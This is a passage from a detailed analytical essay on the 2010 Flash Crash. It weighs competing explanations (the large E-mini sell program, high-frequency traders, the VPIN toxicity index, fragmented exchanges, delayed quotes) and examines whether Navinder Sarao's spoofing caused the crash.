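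The test's failure to detect a change doesn't prove that nothing changed. The fall lasted 808 seconds, and the test allowed about two dozen relationships to shift, so it could have missed a moderate shift. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that these sixteen accounts suddenly switched to an unusual strategy or left the market. Their share of trading fell from 34% on the earlier days to 29% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual.

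These firms could still have done harm without changing how they traded. A firm that always sells once it holds too much causes little trouble when others are waiting to buy, but on 6 May firms with this habit sold contracts back into a nearly empty order book.

The paper also shows that these firms made a larger share of aggressive sales just before prices fell. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for about 34% of all aggressive sales, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold at a price before the best buying price dropped. The pattern was similar on 6 May. Such trading might push the price down, or the firms might have seen sooner than others that it was about to fall.

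The authors don't say whether the baseline equation shows trades moving prices or prices prompting trades, because "prices and inventories are jointly determined". A firm's sale can lower the price, and a lower price can prompt the firm to sell, both within the same second. Without records of cancelled orders, they also couldn't tell whether high-frequency traders were reacting to buyers who had just withdrawn.

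### Was the order too small to matter?

The CME's owner, CME Group, disputed the report's emphasis the day after it appeared. Its chairman had already told the Senate that the E-mini was not a cause. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and under 9% of those traded while the selling program ran. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, ending at 2:45:28, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group called the order legitimate and said other traders did not know its total size.

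The 1.3% figure is irrelevant because it compares twenty minutes' selling with a whole day's trading. The 5% figure is a better objection, but it can be consistent with the program's 9% target because that target applied to the previous minute's volume. If trading grows by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 5% of the later minute's. Some of the program's limit orders may also have gone unfilled as the price fell below them.

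A share of all sales is still a poor measure of pressure on the price when firms are reselling the same contracts to each other, so net sales are more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the agencies, fundamental sellers (investors who weren't simply passing contracts on) sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 were over 40% of those net sales. Without the program's sales, fundamental sellers would have sold roughly 45,000 contracts, fewer than fundamental buyers bought.

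The order looks decisive in that subtraction only if everyone else would have acted the same way without it. Some of the buyers came in because the price had fallen, and some of the other sellers may have sold for the same reason. The agencies put total net selling at about 15 times its level in the same thirteen minutes on the previous three days. Fundamental sellers other than the program were also selling at more than eight times the usual rate.

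CME Group was not the only firm with a commercial interest in the answer. Themis Trading's *The Internalizers and The Flash Crash; Let's Talk Real Villains* (2010) drew attention to a letter titled "Waddell Stupidity Caused The Crash" by Dave Cummings, the owner of the high-frequency trading firm Tradebot. CME Group (2015) went further than its first reply, claiming that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That misdescribes the 2010 report, in which the first of the two liquidity crises took place in the E-mini and arbitrage carried the selling pressure from there into shares.

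### Did the program take the last buyers?

Nanex became the report's most persistent critic. ai-CIO called the firm a "one-outfit opposition party" to the accepted explanations. In Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, Nanex argued that Waddell's trades did "not occur near the ignition point" of the crash.

Its most specific objection was that the program had always posted sell orders and waited for buyers. If that is right, the program used up no buy orders itself. In the invented order book, this would be like offering the 700 shares at $100.50 instead of selling them at whatever buyers would pay.

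An early version of the paper by Kirilenko and his co-authors said that high-frequency traders at first "provided liquidity" to the sell program and later "competed for liquidity" with it, "further amplifying the price impact". In April 2012 Nanex emailed one of the co-authors to ask how anyone could compete for buyers with a seller who never went looking for them. kbit, a user of a traders' forum, reposted the exchange in *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*.

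The co-author replied that a high-frequency trader who buys at the seller's asking price provides liquidity, because the trader takes on contracts that the seller wants to get rid of. Nanex pointed to the paper's own footnote, which used the ordinary market definition that a trader with an order waiting in the book provides liquidity and a trader who trades against that order takes it. The co-author agreed that the terminology was confusing and said the same problem had come up after the 1987 crash.

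Nanex was right about the wording, but its treatment of the confusion as a sign of dishonest research seems too harsh. One definition is based on who was in a hurry to trade, and the other on who ended up carrying the risk. A seller who only waits for buyers can still start the sequence in the official report, in which high-frequency traders buy the contracts, reach the most they are willing to hold, and then sell aggressively. But those traders would then be the ones using up the buy orders, so more of the blame would shift from the program to them.

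The factual claim also seems to be wrong, because Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the program's orders were market orders. The other half were limit orders, but some of those may also have traded at once. A limit order to sell does so if its price is low enough for a waiting buyer, and limit orders of all kinds produced over 90% of E-mini trading on the days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. At least half the program's orders were therefore placed to trade immediately with waiting buyers.

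Kirilenko and colleagues were more cautious about the high-frequency traders in the published version of their paper. They wrote that the traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts "coincided with significant additional price declines".

### Did arbitrage fail?

Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the sale did so much damage because arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally a large seller of E-minis reaches buyers in other markets indirectly, because arbitrageurs pass some of the sale on to people who want to buy SPY. If arbitrage stops, the seller has only the E-mini's own buyers, and the price must fall further to attract them. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this "suggestive" and add that such a breakdown can be extremely costly to the seller.

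In INSEAD Knowledge, they reported that just before the crash, prices for the same shares began to differ across trading venues. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. We would expect this order if failed arbitrage helped cause the falls. But it could also appear if something else, such as firms withdrawing from a share, first allowed its prices to diverge and then left it without buyers.

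According to the official report, arbitrageurs were active during the steep fall and their trading spread it from one market to the next, but near the low they may have been unable or unwilling to buy enough. Menkveld and Yueshen argue instead that the absence of arbitrage made the fall worse. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage first carried the selling into shares and then broke down.

The depth figures suggest that arbitrage between these two products could have provided only limited help at the very end. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for about 600,000 shares of SPY, equivalent to 1,200 E-mini contracts, and the E-mini's book had buy orders for fewer than 1,050. Perfect arbitrage would have roughly doubled the buy orders available to sellers, while the program alone was selling thousands of contracts a minute. Arbitrage might have helped more a few minutes earlier, when SPY's book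 was presumably fuller, or through the individual shares in the index.

### The 40,000 contracts sold during the recovery

The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time the E-mini reached its low. It sold the other 40,000 between then and about 2:51, as prices rose. Therefore, only about $1.9 billion of the familiar $4.1 billion in sales could have caused the fall. Other traders could have reacted to the unsold contracts only if they guessed that more selling was coming.

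The program also sold much faster while the price was recovering, averaging about 7,000 contracts a minute after the pause compared with about 2,700 before it. This is consistent with a rule that followed volume and ignored price. If the program's selling alone had been enough to drive the E-mini down, the price should have fallen again after 2:45:33.

The agencies can answer that the same sale affects different markets differently. New buyers had arrived during the pause, many presumably attracted by a price that had dropped 5% in under five minutes. They could absorb 7,000 contracts a minute, whereas the buyers at 2:44 could not absorb far fewer. This answer is reasonable and fits the report's emphasis on thinning liquidity. But it makes the number of willing buyers at least as important as the program, and the report explains the program's selling much better than it explains why so many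 buyers had left the E-mini before 2:32.

The evidence supports the report's claim that the order was an important part of the selling. It produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year and supplied over 40% of fundamental sellers' net sales before the low. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports that a later study of the full order book by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also treated the order, together with the unsettled market, as a sufficient explanation. The claim that high-frequency traders deepened the fall is plausible but less well supported, because the sales used as evidence could have been a response to falling prices as well as a cause.

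## What other causes have been read from the same data?

Other researchers examined largely the same trades and quotes as the agencies, looking for what had weakened the market before the large sell order or for a different cause. They mostly agreed about which trades had taken place but measured different things: how one-sided the trading was, how closely one trade followed another, or how many exchanges shared the trading. Their choice of measure strongly influenced which cause they found.

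### An index of one-sided trading

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010) that trading had become increasingly "toxic" in the hours and days before the crash, meaning that market makers may have been losing money to better-informed traders without realising it. They thought the crash might not have happened if the firms supplying liquidity had stayed in the market. López de Prado ran high-frequency futures trading at Tudor, an investment firm.

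Their index is called VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Traders who know a price is about to fall will all sell, while uninformed buyers and sellers roughly cancel out, so one-sided trading may indicate informed trading. In the underlying model, informed orders arrive at an average rate αμ, where α is the chance of news and μ is the rate at which informed traders act on it. Uninformed buy and sell orders each arrive at rate ε. The informed share of all orders is therefore αμ ÷ (αμ + 2ε).

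Nobody can observe those rates directly. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, therefore put trades, in order, into *n* buckets of *V* contracts each. They use the average gap between buying (B) and selling (S) in place of αμ, and the bucket size in place of αμ + 2ε:

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) ÷ (n × V)

Here are four invented buckets of 100 contracts.

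| Bucket | Buy volume | Sell volume | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 80 |

The gaps add up to 150, so VPIN is 150 ÷ 400, or 0.375. If the next bucket has 20 buys and 80 sells, it replaces bucket 1 and VPIN rises to 210 ÷ 400, or 0.525. The index runs from 0 to 1, and heavy buying raises it as much as heavy selling.

For the E-mini, each bucket held a fiftieth of an average day's volume, about 40,000 contracts, and the index averaged over the latest 50 buckets. The index updates about 50 times on a normal day, but it updated 137 times on 6 May.

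Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, quote the claim that made the index famous. VPIN's creators wrote in a 2011 article that it was in the top 10% of its range by 11:55 a.m. and the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. It had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini, they wrote, by 2:30 p.m., which was two minutes before the sell program started.

Even if all of this is right, VPIN would help explain why the market was too fragile to absorb the sell order, not replace the order as a cause of the crash. It would also have been commercially valuable as a warning signal. Tudor owned the VPIN trademark, and Easley and colleagues disclosed that they had applied for a patent and had a financial interest in the index.

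### Which trades were buys?

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buy volume" here counts only trades in which the buyer accepted a waiting sell order. The CFTC's restricted trade file recorded which side had been waiting, but the public trade data did not, so VPIN relies on estimated buy volume.

At first they labeled each minute's trades as buys or sells by comparing the price at the end of the minute with the price a minute earlier. If the price had risen, they counted all the trades as buys. If it had fallen, they counted them all as sells, and if it hadn't changed, they used the previous minute's label.

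Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) showed in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that this makes the index depend on trading speed. They took a sequence of trades that filled a bucket of 1,000 contracts in six minutes and imagined the same trades happening faster.

| Speed of trading | Measured gap, as a share of the bucket |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 0 |
| 4 times | 0.60 |
| 5 times | 0.80 |
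| 6 times | 1.00 |

At six times the original speed, the whole bucket fills within one minute, so the rule gives every trade in it the same label. E-mini buckets filled in less than a minute between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May. VPIN would have risen sharply then even if buying and selling had been evenly matched.

Andersen and Bondarenko also calculated what the measured gap would be if a coin toss decided each minute's label. The gap would average about 0.25 for a bucket spread evenly over ten minutes and 0.5 for one spread evenly over two, and it would always be 1 for a bucket filled within one minute. They compared VPIN with a benchmark of this kind and found that trading speed accounted for nearly all of the index's large movements.

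"Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World" (2012) calculates VPIN with another rule, which divides each minute's volume into buying and selling according to the size of the price change. If the price hasn't moved, half the volume counts as buying. If it has risen by one standard deviation, about 84% does. This avoids labelling volume as all buying or all selling, but it means that a large price change produces a high reading almost by construction, regardless of whether buyers or sellers initiated the trades.

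One could instead label each trade as a buy or a sale by comparing its price with the previous trade's. Easley and colleagues tried a trade-by-trade method but distrusted the result, because VPIN fell to unusually low levels just after the crash, while the market was rising by more than 4%. They thought buying and selling were very unlikely to have been balanced during such a rise. But a price can move a long way on balanced trading when few orders are waiting in the book, so the rise alone doesn't prove the labels were wrong.

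In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) tested both rules against a near-perfect record of which side initiated each trade. Within each bucket, labelling trades individually got 2.3% of them wrong, while the newer rule, applied to one-minute intervals, got 8.3% wrong. The newer rule's errors also increased when prices were volatile, which is when a warning index matters most.

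The explanation of the crash depends on the choice of rule. Using the trade-by-trade version, Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN was flat during the crash and fell sharply as prices recovered. Someone who began with that version would have had little reason to suspect that one-sided trading had made the market fragile.

### Was the index extreme before the crash?

Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. Under the original rule, they put it at 0.53 just before the crash, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or about once a month. Under the newer rule, it had been higher on 49 earlier days. VPIN reached its record high after 3 p.m., when prices had already recovered.

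They also checked whether the result depended on where the first bucket began. They made 400 versions for 6 May, each starting 100 contracts after the one before. The readings at 2:30 ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, and none of the versions reached a record before the crash.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, a reply to Andersen and Bondarenko, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) said that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and argued that independent research refuted the criticism. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, who quote from the reply, Easley and his colleagues considered isolated higher readings in the past irrelevant because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

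Andersen and Bondarenko dispute that too. They calculate that an hour before the crash, the original version was higher than 95.3% of its readings, while the newer version was higher than only 78.7% of its own. They add that their article covered both versions and that its publication was delayed so they could include the newer one.

Percentages of this kind also make high VPIN readings sound rarer than they are. Because the index produces about 50 readings a day, a level that only 10% of readings exceed can still be passed on many days. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer version passed its 90% level on about 16% of trading days. Easley and colleagues used that level in their 2012 paper when they described VPIN as extreme at least two hours before the crash.

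The disagreement about the record is easier to resolve. The 2012 paper says that VPIN reached its highest level on 6 May, without giving a time. The critics agree about the day, but their recalculation, which they offered to share with other researchers, puts the peak too late to have warned of the crash.

### Does VPIN add anything to volume and volatility?

An index could be useful without setting a record if high readings tended to come before large price movements, and Easley and colleagues found that they did. But busy and volatile periods tend to last, so almost any measure that rises with trading volume or recent price changes will predict volatility to some extent.

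Andersen and Bondarenko therefore compared VPIN with simpler measures, including the VIX, an index of expected volatility calculated from S&P 500 option prices. The table shows how much of the variation in the size of later price changes each measure explained on its own.

| Measure | Over the next bucket | Over the next 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| VPIN, original rule | 2% | 8% |
| Coin-toss version, which ignores buying and selling | 8% | 27% |
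| Trading volume over the past day | 9% | 34% |
| VPIN, newer rule | 11% | 39% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

The original VPIN predicted less well than a version that did not separate buys from sells. The newer rule for separating them did better, but Andersen and Bondarenko attribute this to the price changes built into the rule. In their later tests, the newer rule added no predictive power once they accounted for recent volatility.

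The independent research cited in the reply included two studies from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was a research affiliate. In one, researchers tested 16,000 ways of setting up VPIN. With the best settings, volatility was above average after 93% of very high readings. Andersen and Bondarenko ran a similar test on S&P 500 volatility, using recent volatility as the signal. Whenever recent volatility was in its top 5%, later volatility was above average. The Berkeley researchers had tested many futures contracts, some perhaps harder to predict, but their 93% is hard to interpret without a similar comparison with recent volatility.

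Most of these tests concern ordinary days, so VPIN might still be informative in rare emergencies, but one crash is too few to find out. When Andersen and Bondarenko let buying in one bucket of E-mini trades offset selling in another, they found that selling increasingly outweighed buying from about 1 p.m., with a marked jump just after 2. They warn that this may largely repeat what the falling price already showed.

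The evidence that VPIN detected a special danger before the crash is therefore weak. The fall in resting buy orders, which the CFTC's staff could see directly in the rebuilt order book, is better evidence that the market was fragile.

### How much trading did other trading trigger?

Filimonov and Sornette studied how market events cluster in time. Bayraktar and Munk (2017), in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution*, quote their estimate that, at the peak of the crash, "95% of the trading was due to endogenous triggering effects". By that estimate, nearly all trades were reactions to other trades rather than to anything outside the market.

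The estimate relies on the branching ratio, *n*, which is the average number of trades that each trade directly triggers. Suppose that outside events, such as news or an investor's need for cash, cause μ trades a second. Those trades trigger others, which trigger more, so the total per second is μ × (1 + n + n² + …), which equals μ ÷ (1 − n) if *n* is below 1. The triggered share of all trades is then *n*. Each outside trade leads to two trades in total, counting itself, if *n* is 0.5, and to twenty if *n* is 0.95. At 1, the chain no longer dies out on average. The previous section's formula for the sell program has the same form, with 0.09*m* in place of *n*.

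Bayraktar and Munk's own model shows how such a chain could run out of control. Each trader in it has mistaken beliefs about how trades move the price. Some treat a price movement caused by other traders as a trend, and so trade faster. The price then runs out of control under some settings but not others. The model shows that such feedback is possible, but doesn't test whether it happened on 6 May.

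The sell order could still have been a cause if the branching ratio was high, because a chain of reactions has to start somewhere. A high ratio would also weaken CME Group's objection that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest part of the fall. If 95% of trading was a reaction to other trading, a small amount of outside selling could have had a large effect. But the estimate can't show that the sell order was the source. The program set its pace by the previous minute's volume, so a model that uses only the timing of trades might count many of the program's sales as reactions.

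The method can also misclassify a change in outside conditions as a chain reaction. For example, bad news might raise the rate of unrelated trades from ten a second over five minutes to fifty a second over the next five, without any trade triggering another. A model that assumes a steady flow of outside trades can only attribute the increase to triggering, so its ratio will be too high.

The result also depends on how long one trade can influence later ones in the model. If that period is hours instead of seconds, the model may attribute most trading to other trading on calm days as well. A ratio near 1 would then be little help in identifying what was different on 6 May. The estimate is best understood as a measure of how strongly trading may have triggered more trading, and it doesn't explain why the buyers had left earlier in the afternoon.

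### Trading spread across many exchanges

Ananth Madhavan argued that the division of US share trading among many venues helps explain the extreme prices in individual shares and exchange-traded funds.

US rules protect the best price on each exchange, but not orders at worse prices. Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $100 and another 100 at $97, while exchange B has buyers for 100 at $100 and 500 at $99.50. Someone selling 300 shares can send 100 to B, which uses up its best price, and the other 200 to A. The last 100 shares sell for $97, although buyers on B were still offering $99.50. The seller can do this with intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes at once without checking prices elsewhere, because the sender has dealt with the protected quotes separately.

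Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 jumps and falls in share prices from three months of 2008 and from May 2010. Each consisted of at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction, totalling more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They classed 68% as the result of sweep orders and concluded that the rules and the fragmented market were mainly to blame.

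Their classification shows how an order reached the exchange, but not why the trader was in a hurry. Golub and colleagues also report a finding by Wood, Upson and McInish that, during the crash on 6 May, sweep orders made up 32% of share volume but contributed more than half of the variation in prices. This finding has the same problem, because sweep orders may have made the falls worse, or traders may have used them because prices were already falling.

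Fragmentation can make trouble in one share spread to a fund that holds it. A firm that quotes prices for an exchange-traded fund values the fund using the prices of the shares it holds, so if the firm can't trust those prices, it has good reason to stop quoting the fund too. That would fit the large number of exchange-traded funds among the securities with cancelled trades. Fragmentation explains part of how the crash spread to single shares and funds, but it can't explain why the E-mini fell first, since the E-mini traded on only one exchange.

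### Delayed quotes and floods of messages

Nanex's explanation competes more directly with the official account. As Golub and colleagues summarise it, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotes on the public feed and a flood of quotes combined with bad news from Greece and E-mini sales to start what Nanex called the "freak sell-off".

A delayed quote can make a fast fall in prices worse. Suppose the best buying price for a share is $98.50 on other exchanges and has dropped to $98 on the New York Stock Exchange, but the public feed still shows $99 for New York. Brokers who rely on the feed will send their customers' sell orders to New York, where the orders trade at $98 or less and push the price down further. Nanex also suspected quote stuffing, in which a trader sends a huge number of orders and cancels them almost at once, possibly to slow down competitors' systems.

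The official report counted doubts about data among the reasons firms stopped trading, but it did not accept delayed data as the primary cause. On that view, the delays helped the crash spread through the share market. A separate fault in trade reporting became known only in 2016.

Delays in New York could have caused the first fall only if they began before the E-mini's steep drop at 2:41 and then affected prices in Chicago. Arbitrage could have carried their effect there, but E-mini traders had the CME's own data and didn't need New York quotes to see that buyers were leaving. Nanex's explanation also includes the sale of E-minis, so even by its account delayed quotes were not the only cause.

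Testing the claim about quote stuffing would require message data, and even those data couldn't show whether a firm meant to slow others down or was running a faulty program.

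## Why did spoofing go unnoticed in the records, and did it cause the crash?

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house on the outskirts of London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. In *The Flash Crash Case Against Sarao*, law professors Filler and Markham (2015) called the lawsuit "somewhat of a surprise" because the agency seemed to have stuck to its original explanation for more than four years.

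### How the orders worked

According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao's main tool was a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once. The orders were one tick (0.25 index points) apart, and the lowest was usually three or four ticks above the best selling price. They could be filled only after buyers had bought everything offered at lower prices. When the market price moved, the program moved the orders to keep them visible but above the best selling price.

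Many traders compare the quantities waiting on each side of the order book, some of them using programs. They may take a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to drop, and if enough of them sell in response, the price drops. The CFTC alleged that Sarao sold real contracts while the layered orders were in the book and bought them back at a lower price. When he switched the program off, he bought contracts and sold them as the price rebounded.

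On 4 May 2010, for example, the best selling price at noon was 1,172.50. The program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. Over the next twelve minutes it changed each order about 152 times, then cancelled all four without selling any contracts.

Traders often cancel genuine orders, so a cancellation alone doesn't show that an order was a spoof. But Sarao's layered orders were very different from other traders' orders. On the twelve days the CFTC used as examples, his averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders, and the program changed each one 161 times on average. It cancelled more than 99% of them unfilled, while other traders cancelled less than 49% of their similarly sized orders without a trade.

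The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) also quotes a June 2009 email in which Sarao asked for "a cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order if the market got near it. According to Fortune (2016), his defence was that he meant to throw off high-frequency traders.

On 6 May Sarao ran the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. The first run, in the morning, lasted about seven minutes, and the longest ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. The longest run began with five sell orders totalling 3,000 contracts, and a sixth at about 2:13 raised the total to 3,600. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book. The program replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times, over twice a second, and none of them traded. Sarao also placed 135 sell orders by hand between 1:33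 and 2:45, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them unfilled. He made about $879,000 that day.

The 20 to 29% figure seems to cover only the ten price levels that traders can see. The CFTC alleged that by 2:40 Sarao's 3,600 contracts nearly equalled the entire buy side, but at 2:30 the whole book had held buy orders for roughly 48,000. His orders were therefore a large share of the orders other traders could see but a much smaller share of all those waiting to trade.

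### The warnings and the whistleblower

The CME had noticed Sarao before the crash. According to the Department of Justice, the CME contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had entered before the market opened and then cancelled, which seemed to affect the indicative opening price. In a later filing, the Department of Justice (2015) dated the start of his scheme to January 2009.

On 23 March 2010 the exchange told Sarao's broker that Sarao had just received 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes, each with the text "This order is not in the book". The broker's compliance staff found that he was using an automated program and appeared to be deleting "a huge amount of orders a second". Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did almost around the clock.

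The CME followed up on the pre-opening orders with a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. On 25 May Sarao told his broker that he had called the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass". He was still trading E-minis in April 2015.

The case against Sarao began when an outsider who had studied the crash brought his conduct to the authorities' attention, according to a Bloomberg report that cited the whistleblower's lawyer. Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm, says both sets of charges relied on its client's information, though the firm has an interest in saying so. The Justice Department then hired a consulting group to go through Sarao's trading.

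### Why the 2010 investigators missed him

Kirilenko told Bloomberg that the 2010 study of the futures market had relied primarily on completed transactions. Sarao's layered orders never traded, so they did not appear in that data.

Sarao's real trades did appear in the records, but they would have made him look like a busy day trader. On 4 May he was the fifth-largest trader in the E-mini, with 130,030 contracts bought and sold, and he ended the day with no position. Kirilenko and colleagues may well have classed him as an opportunistic trader, a mixed group, because his holdings swung too widely for an intermediary. During one forty-minute period that day he went from more than 2,000 contracts long to more than 1,500 short. The limit for an intermediary's typical swing was 0.5% of its daily volume, which for him would have been about 650 contracts.

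But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because by July 2010 CFTC staff had also rebuilt the order book. Their chart, in which buy and sell orders looked roughly even, covered only the five best prices on each side. If the lowest of Sarao's orders was three ticks above the best selling price, the chart would have included only his two lowest orders, at the fourth- and fifth-best prices. The other three or four would have been too far from the market price.

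Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, had used the same fifth-best prices to show the Senate a surplus of sell orders. One of Sarao's 600-contract orders would normally have been at that level. Gensler may have unknowingly shown the senators a small part of the spoofing two weeks after it happened.

To find the person responsible, investigators would have had to sort the waiting sell orders by owner. Every order at the CME carried a code identifying the trader, and the consulting group later used Sarao's code to follow his orders. Kirilenko had said in May 2010 that staff were looking at cancellations and who had made them, but the final report did not identify Sarao. It concentrated on who had sold and why buyers had left, and someone who kept offering to sell but never did would not stand out in either inquiry.

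In 2014 Duffy, the CME's executive chairman, told another Senate committee that the exchange kept "a complete and comprehensive audit trail of every message". This was probably true, but Sarao was still trading at the time. After Sarao's arrest, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar called for an investigation into whether the agencies had botched their analysis of the crash.

### When the orders left the book

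Sarao's program ended its long run by cancelling its layered orders at 2:40:12.553 p.m. Eastern time (both complaints use Chicago time, an hour earlier). The CFTC dates the start of the steep fall to 2:41, so those orders had been gone for more than 45 seconds when the fall began. The program seems to have run again later in the day, because its total running time is about five minutes longer than the time between its first orders and 2:40. But neither complaint describes a run during the steep fall.

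The timing fits poorly with the government's case. The CFTC also alleged that the price typically rebounded once Sarao switched the program off, but on 6 May it fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

His hand-placed orders continued until about 2:45, and the CFTC did not say how many came after 2:41. But 135 orders in 72 minutes is fewer than two a minute, and he usually cancelled such orders within two seconds. Unless he placed most of them near the end, they were in the order book for only a few seconds of each minute.

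If the layered orders contributed to the crash, they must have had most of their effect earlier, while they were still visible, by pushing down the price or discouraging buyers. This is consistent with the CFTC's allegation that Sarao's actions contributed to an imbalance, which in turn contributed to conditions that caused the E-mini to fall 3.61% between 12:17 and 2:40, before the crash. Linking his actions to the crash itself depends on the further claim that the imbalance left the market short of buyers.

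### The government's causal case

The main evidence came from Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley who wrote a declaration for the CFTC. He compared the imbalance between sell and buy orders with the average price change over the next five seconds. He also used a model in which imbalances, trades and prices could affect one another. Both analyses linked a surplus of sell orders to a lower price.

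The Justice Department described similar evidence from an unnamed expert. On a sample of days in April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 500 contracts on average when Sarao's program was off and by about 3,000 when it was on. His own orders presumably made up most of that difference, since the program typically added 2,000 to 3,000 contracts. These figures show that he made the order book look lopsided, but they don't measure how other traders reacted.

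Hendershott's declaration ends by stating that the layering contributed to imbalances and conditions which "the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration prior to the Flash Crash". The lawyer Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, objected that everyone with an order in the book contributes to one side of it. He also pointed out that Hendershott was repeating the regulators' view of the crash instead of testing it. He asked how the CFTC could be sure that trading with such a limited effect on about 800 other days had mattered so much on this one.

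We can make a rough comparison using the government's examples. The table shows seven periods when Sarao ran the program. The figures for 6 May come from the complaints, and we calculated the other price changes from prices given in the complaints.

| Date | Contracts in layered orders | Minutes in the book | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2010 | 2,700 | 7 | −0.67% |
| 5 May 2010 | 2,450 | 22 | −0.11% |
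| 6 May 2010, morning | 2,100 | 7 | −0.39% |
| 6 May 2010, from 12:17 p.m. | 3,000, then 3,600 | 143 | −3.61% |
| 28 January 2011 | 2,700 | 56 | −0.29% |
| 22 February 2011 | 2,700 | 51 | −0.13% |
| 4 March 2011 | 2,400 | 56 | −0.26% |

The price fell every time, but prosecutors chose these examples, and Sarao may have turned on the program when he already expected a fall. The size of the fall had little to do with the size of the orders or how long they stayed. On 27 April the price dropped more in seven minutes than it did in nearly an hour on 28 January, with the same number of contracts in the book. Something other than the layering must account for much of the difference.

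Sarao's profits also suggest that his effect on the price was small. farmdoc daily calculated that on most of the days in the complaint he made about one tick, or $12.50, per contract traded, and usually less. Profits that small are hard to reconcile with large distortions on ordinary days, though they don't directly measure how far he moved the price, since he might have captured only part of the movement.

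### Testing the effect on prices

The most detailed challenge came from the economist Aldrich, the law professor and former SEC commissioner Grundfest, and the astrophysicist Laughlin. In a 2016 draft paper, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, they concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash.

They bought the CME's depth data for the E-mini and combined it with Nasdaq's order messages for SPY and a record of SPY trades on all the exchanges. Because the depth data doesn't identify traders, they could measure the imbalance but had to rely on the government's description of Sarao's part in it.

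They began by comparing 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed a similar path between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. on both days, except for the crash and recovery. Trading built up at a similar rate, and the largest burst of messages came in August. Yet the market stayed orderly that afternoon, so heavy message traffic and nervous trading can't have been enough to cause a crash.

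On the afternoon of 6 May, sell orders increasingly outnumbered buy orders, especially after 2:00. Orders at the four best prices looked fairly balanced, but those at the fifth to tenth did not, which fits both where Sarao placed his orders and the CFTC staff's chart. In the half hour before the crash, the imbalance was far above its usual level for the previous month. But several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances, probably also partly because of Sarao, and the market did not crash on any of them.

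#### The regressions

Aldrich and his co-authors then asked whether an imbalance predicts the next price change. They used 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, two from each month, including 6 May and 9 August 2011. Their basic equation is:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁d(t−1) + ε(t)

Here r(t) is the percentage price change over five seconds, the imbalance d(t−1) is the number of contracts for sale minus the number wanted in the previous five seconds, and ε(t) is the part of the price change that the imbalance doesn't explain. β₁ measures how strongly the imbalance predicts the price change. The table gives β₁ in basis points (hundredths of 1%) for an extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, the typical size of Sarao's layering.

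| Price levels | All 34 days | Without 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | +0.0647 | +0.0698 |
| 2nd and 3rd | +0.0072 | +0.0087 |
| 4th to 7th | −0.0135 | −0.0084 |
| 8th to 10th | −0.0099 | −0.0062 |
| All ten | −0.0026 | +0.0003 |

Sarao usually placed his orders at about the fourth to seventh levels of the order book. An extra 2,400 contracts at those levels predict a price 0.0135 basis points lower five seconds later, which is less than a hundredth of a tick. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as much, in the minutes before trading paused.

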